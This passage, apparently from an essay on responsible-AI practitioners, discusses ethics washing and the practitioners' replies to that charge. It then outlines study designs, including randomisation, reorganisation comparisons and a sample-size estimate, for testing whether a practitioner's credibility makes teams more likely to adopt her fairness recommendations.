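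Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports how Metcalf and Moss presented the work at a seminar. They described three beliefs in Silicon Valley that limit what ethics owners can do:

- Meritocracy, the belief that success reflects individual ability, can turn ethics into a matter of personal choice and remove blame from the company.
- Technological solutionism, the belief that technology can solve every problem, leads companies to treat social harms as technical faults.
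- Market fundamentalism, the belief that markets should decide which ideas are good, pushes ethics owners towards measures that don't affect profits.

An ethics owner who must work within these beliefs may achieve little beyond what the company would have accepted anyway, while the company can point to her as evidence of its good intentions. Moss also observed that many of the hardest social problems "arise from products that work exactly as intended". A feature that keeps people scrolling late at night could work equally well for every group and pass its fairness review. None of the four counts would show a problem, and the company could truthfully say that responsible-AI staff had reviewed it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate audits can hide problems and give cover to badly designed AI.

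Ali and colleagues build on this analysis, but they answer the charge of ethics washing by arguing that practitioners do get some products changed, if unevenly. Research on decoupling would predict such uneven results. Ali and colleagues note that organisations with a gap between their procedures and their results tend to go through repeated waves of reform or small, gradual changes, and seldom change completely. However, they rely mostly on practitioners' own accounts and don't count how many changes practitioners achieved, which weakens their reply.

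The criticism and the reply can both be true of one company. The chat company's 12 improvements may have helped thousands of people, and its press office can still use the 45 reviews to suggest that all of its products are fair. The practitioner's effect depends on what would have happened without her. Her defenders would need to show that the improvements wouldn't have happened anyway. The critics would need to show that the company would otherwise have faced more pressure from regulators or journalists, and that this pressure would have achieved more than she did. Neither side appears to have done this. The critics' version is easier to believe where a regulator is ready to act and accepts the reviews as a reason to wait than for a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

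If the press office wants to announce that the company reviewed 45 launches, the practitioner can ask it to add that teams shipped 22 of the 90 recommended fixes. The office will probably drop the announcement instead, which at least avoids misleading anyone. She can also include all four counts in every report to executives and correct, in writing, any claim that a product is fair because it was reviewed.

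### Testing whether credibility leads to adoption

Much of the advice to practitioners assumes that teams adopt more recommendations from someone they find credible. This is plausible, and some of the research on armies, laboratories and hospitals supports it indirectly. But practitioners who describe a trusting relationship and a successful fix can't easily know whether one caused the other. A convincing study would have to rule out several other explanations:

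| Another explanation | How a study could rule it out |
|---|---|
| Teams that care about fairness both trust the practitioner and accept more advice | Choose at random which teams she gets to know first |
| Teams trust her because an earlier fix went well | Ask teams what they think of her before the review starts, and compare teams with similar histories |
| She asks for less from teams she gets on with | Have someone who doesn't know the teams write the recommendations |
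| Her visits work as reminders, whatever teams think of her | Have a stranger give other teams the same reminders and information |
| She remembers her successes better than her failures | Take the results from release records |

The study would also need to measure credibility separately from adoption. Researchers could ask product managers whether they think the practitioner is competent, understands their constraints and means to help. If researchers inferred her credibility from a team's cooperation, they would be assuming the link they set out to test.

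A practitioner can't get to know every team at once, so she could choose at random which teams to start with. For six months, she would spend time with half of the teams and do small favours for them, while the other half would get the same information by email from a colleague they had never met. She should leave out any product that might be doing serious harm, because its users shouldn't have to wait for the sake of an experiment.

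The main difficulty is collecting enough recommendations. Suppose teams normally ship 24% of them, as in the worked example, and credibility raises this to 36%. Researchers would need about 230 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two recommendations per review, that is 230 reviews in total, or about five years of work at the chat company. They would need even more if recommendations to the same team tend to succeed or fail together, which they probably do. Several companies would have to take part and let researchers see which problems they chose not to fix.

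Reorganisations might provide an easier test. When a company moves practitioners between product groups for reasons unrelated to fairness, some teams lose a contact they trusted and others keep theirs. Researchers could compare how the share of fixes that ship changes in the two groups, much as Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks. They would have to exclude teams that also got a new manager or new goals, which might leave few to compare.

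A simpler experiment would show product managers the same written recommendation but randomly vary what they learn about its author. Some would read that she had worked with four similar teams and met every deadline, and others would read only her name and job title. Researchers could run this in weeks, and it would isolate the effect of credibility well. But it would measure only what managers say they would do, and teams that agree to fairness work don't always do it.

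Deng and colleagues call for researchers to test responsible-AI methods inside companies and follow them over longer periods, though they acknowledge that access is hard to get. In a good trial, researchers would keep measuring until they could tell whether users were better off. If teams that trust the practitioner ship more of her fixes but the model still makes as many mistakes about the same people, improving the fixes matters more than building better relationships.
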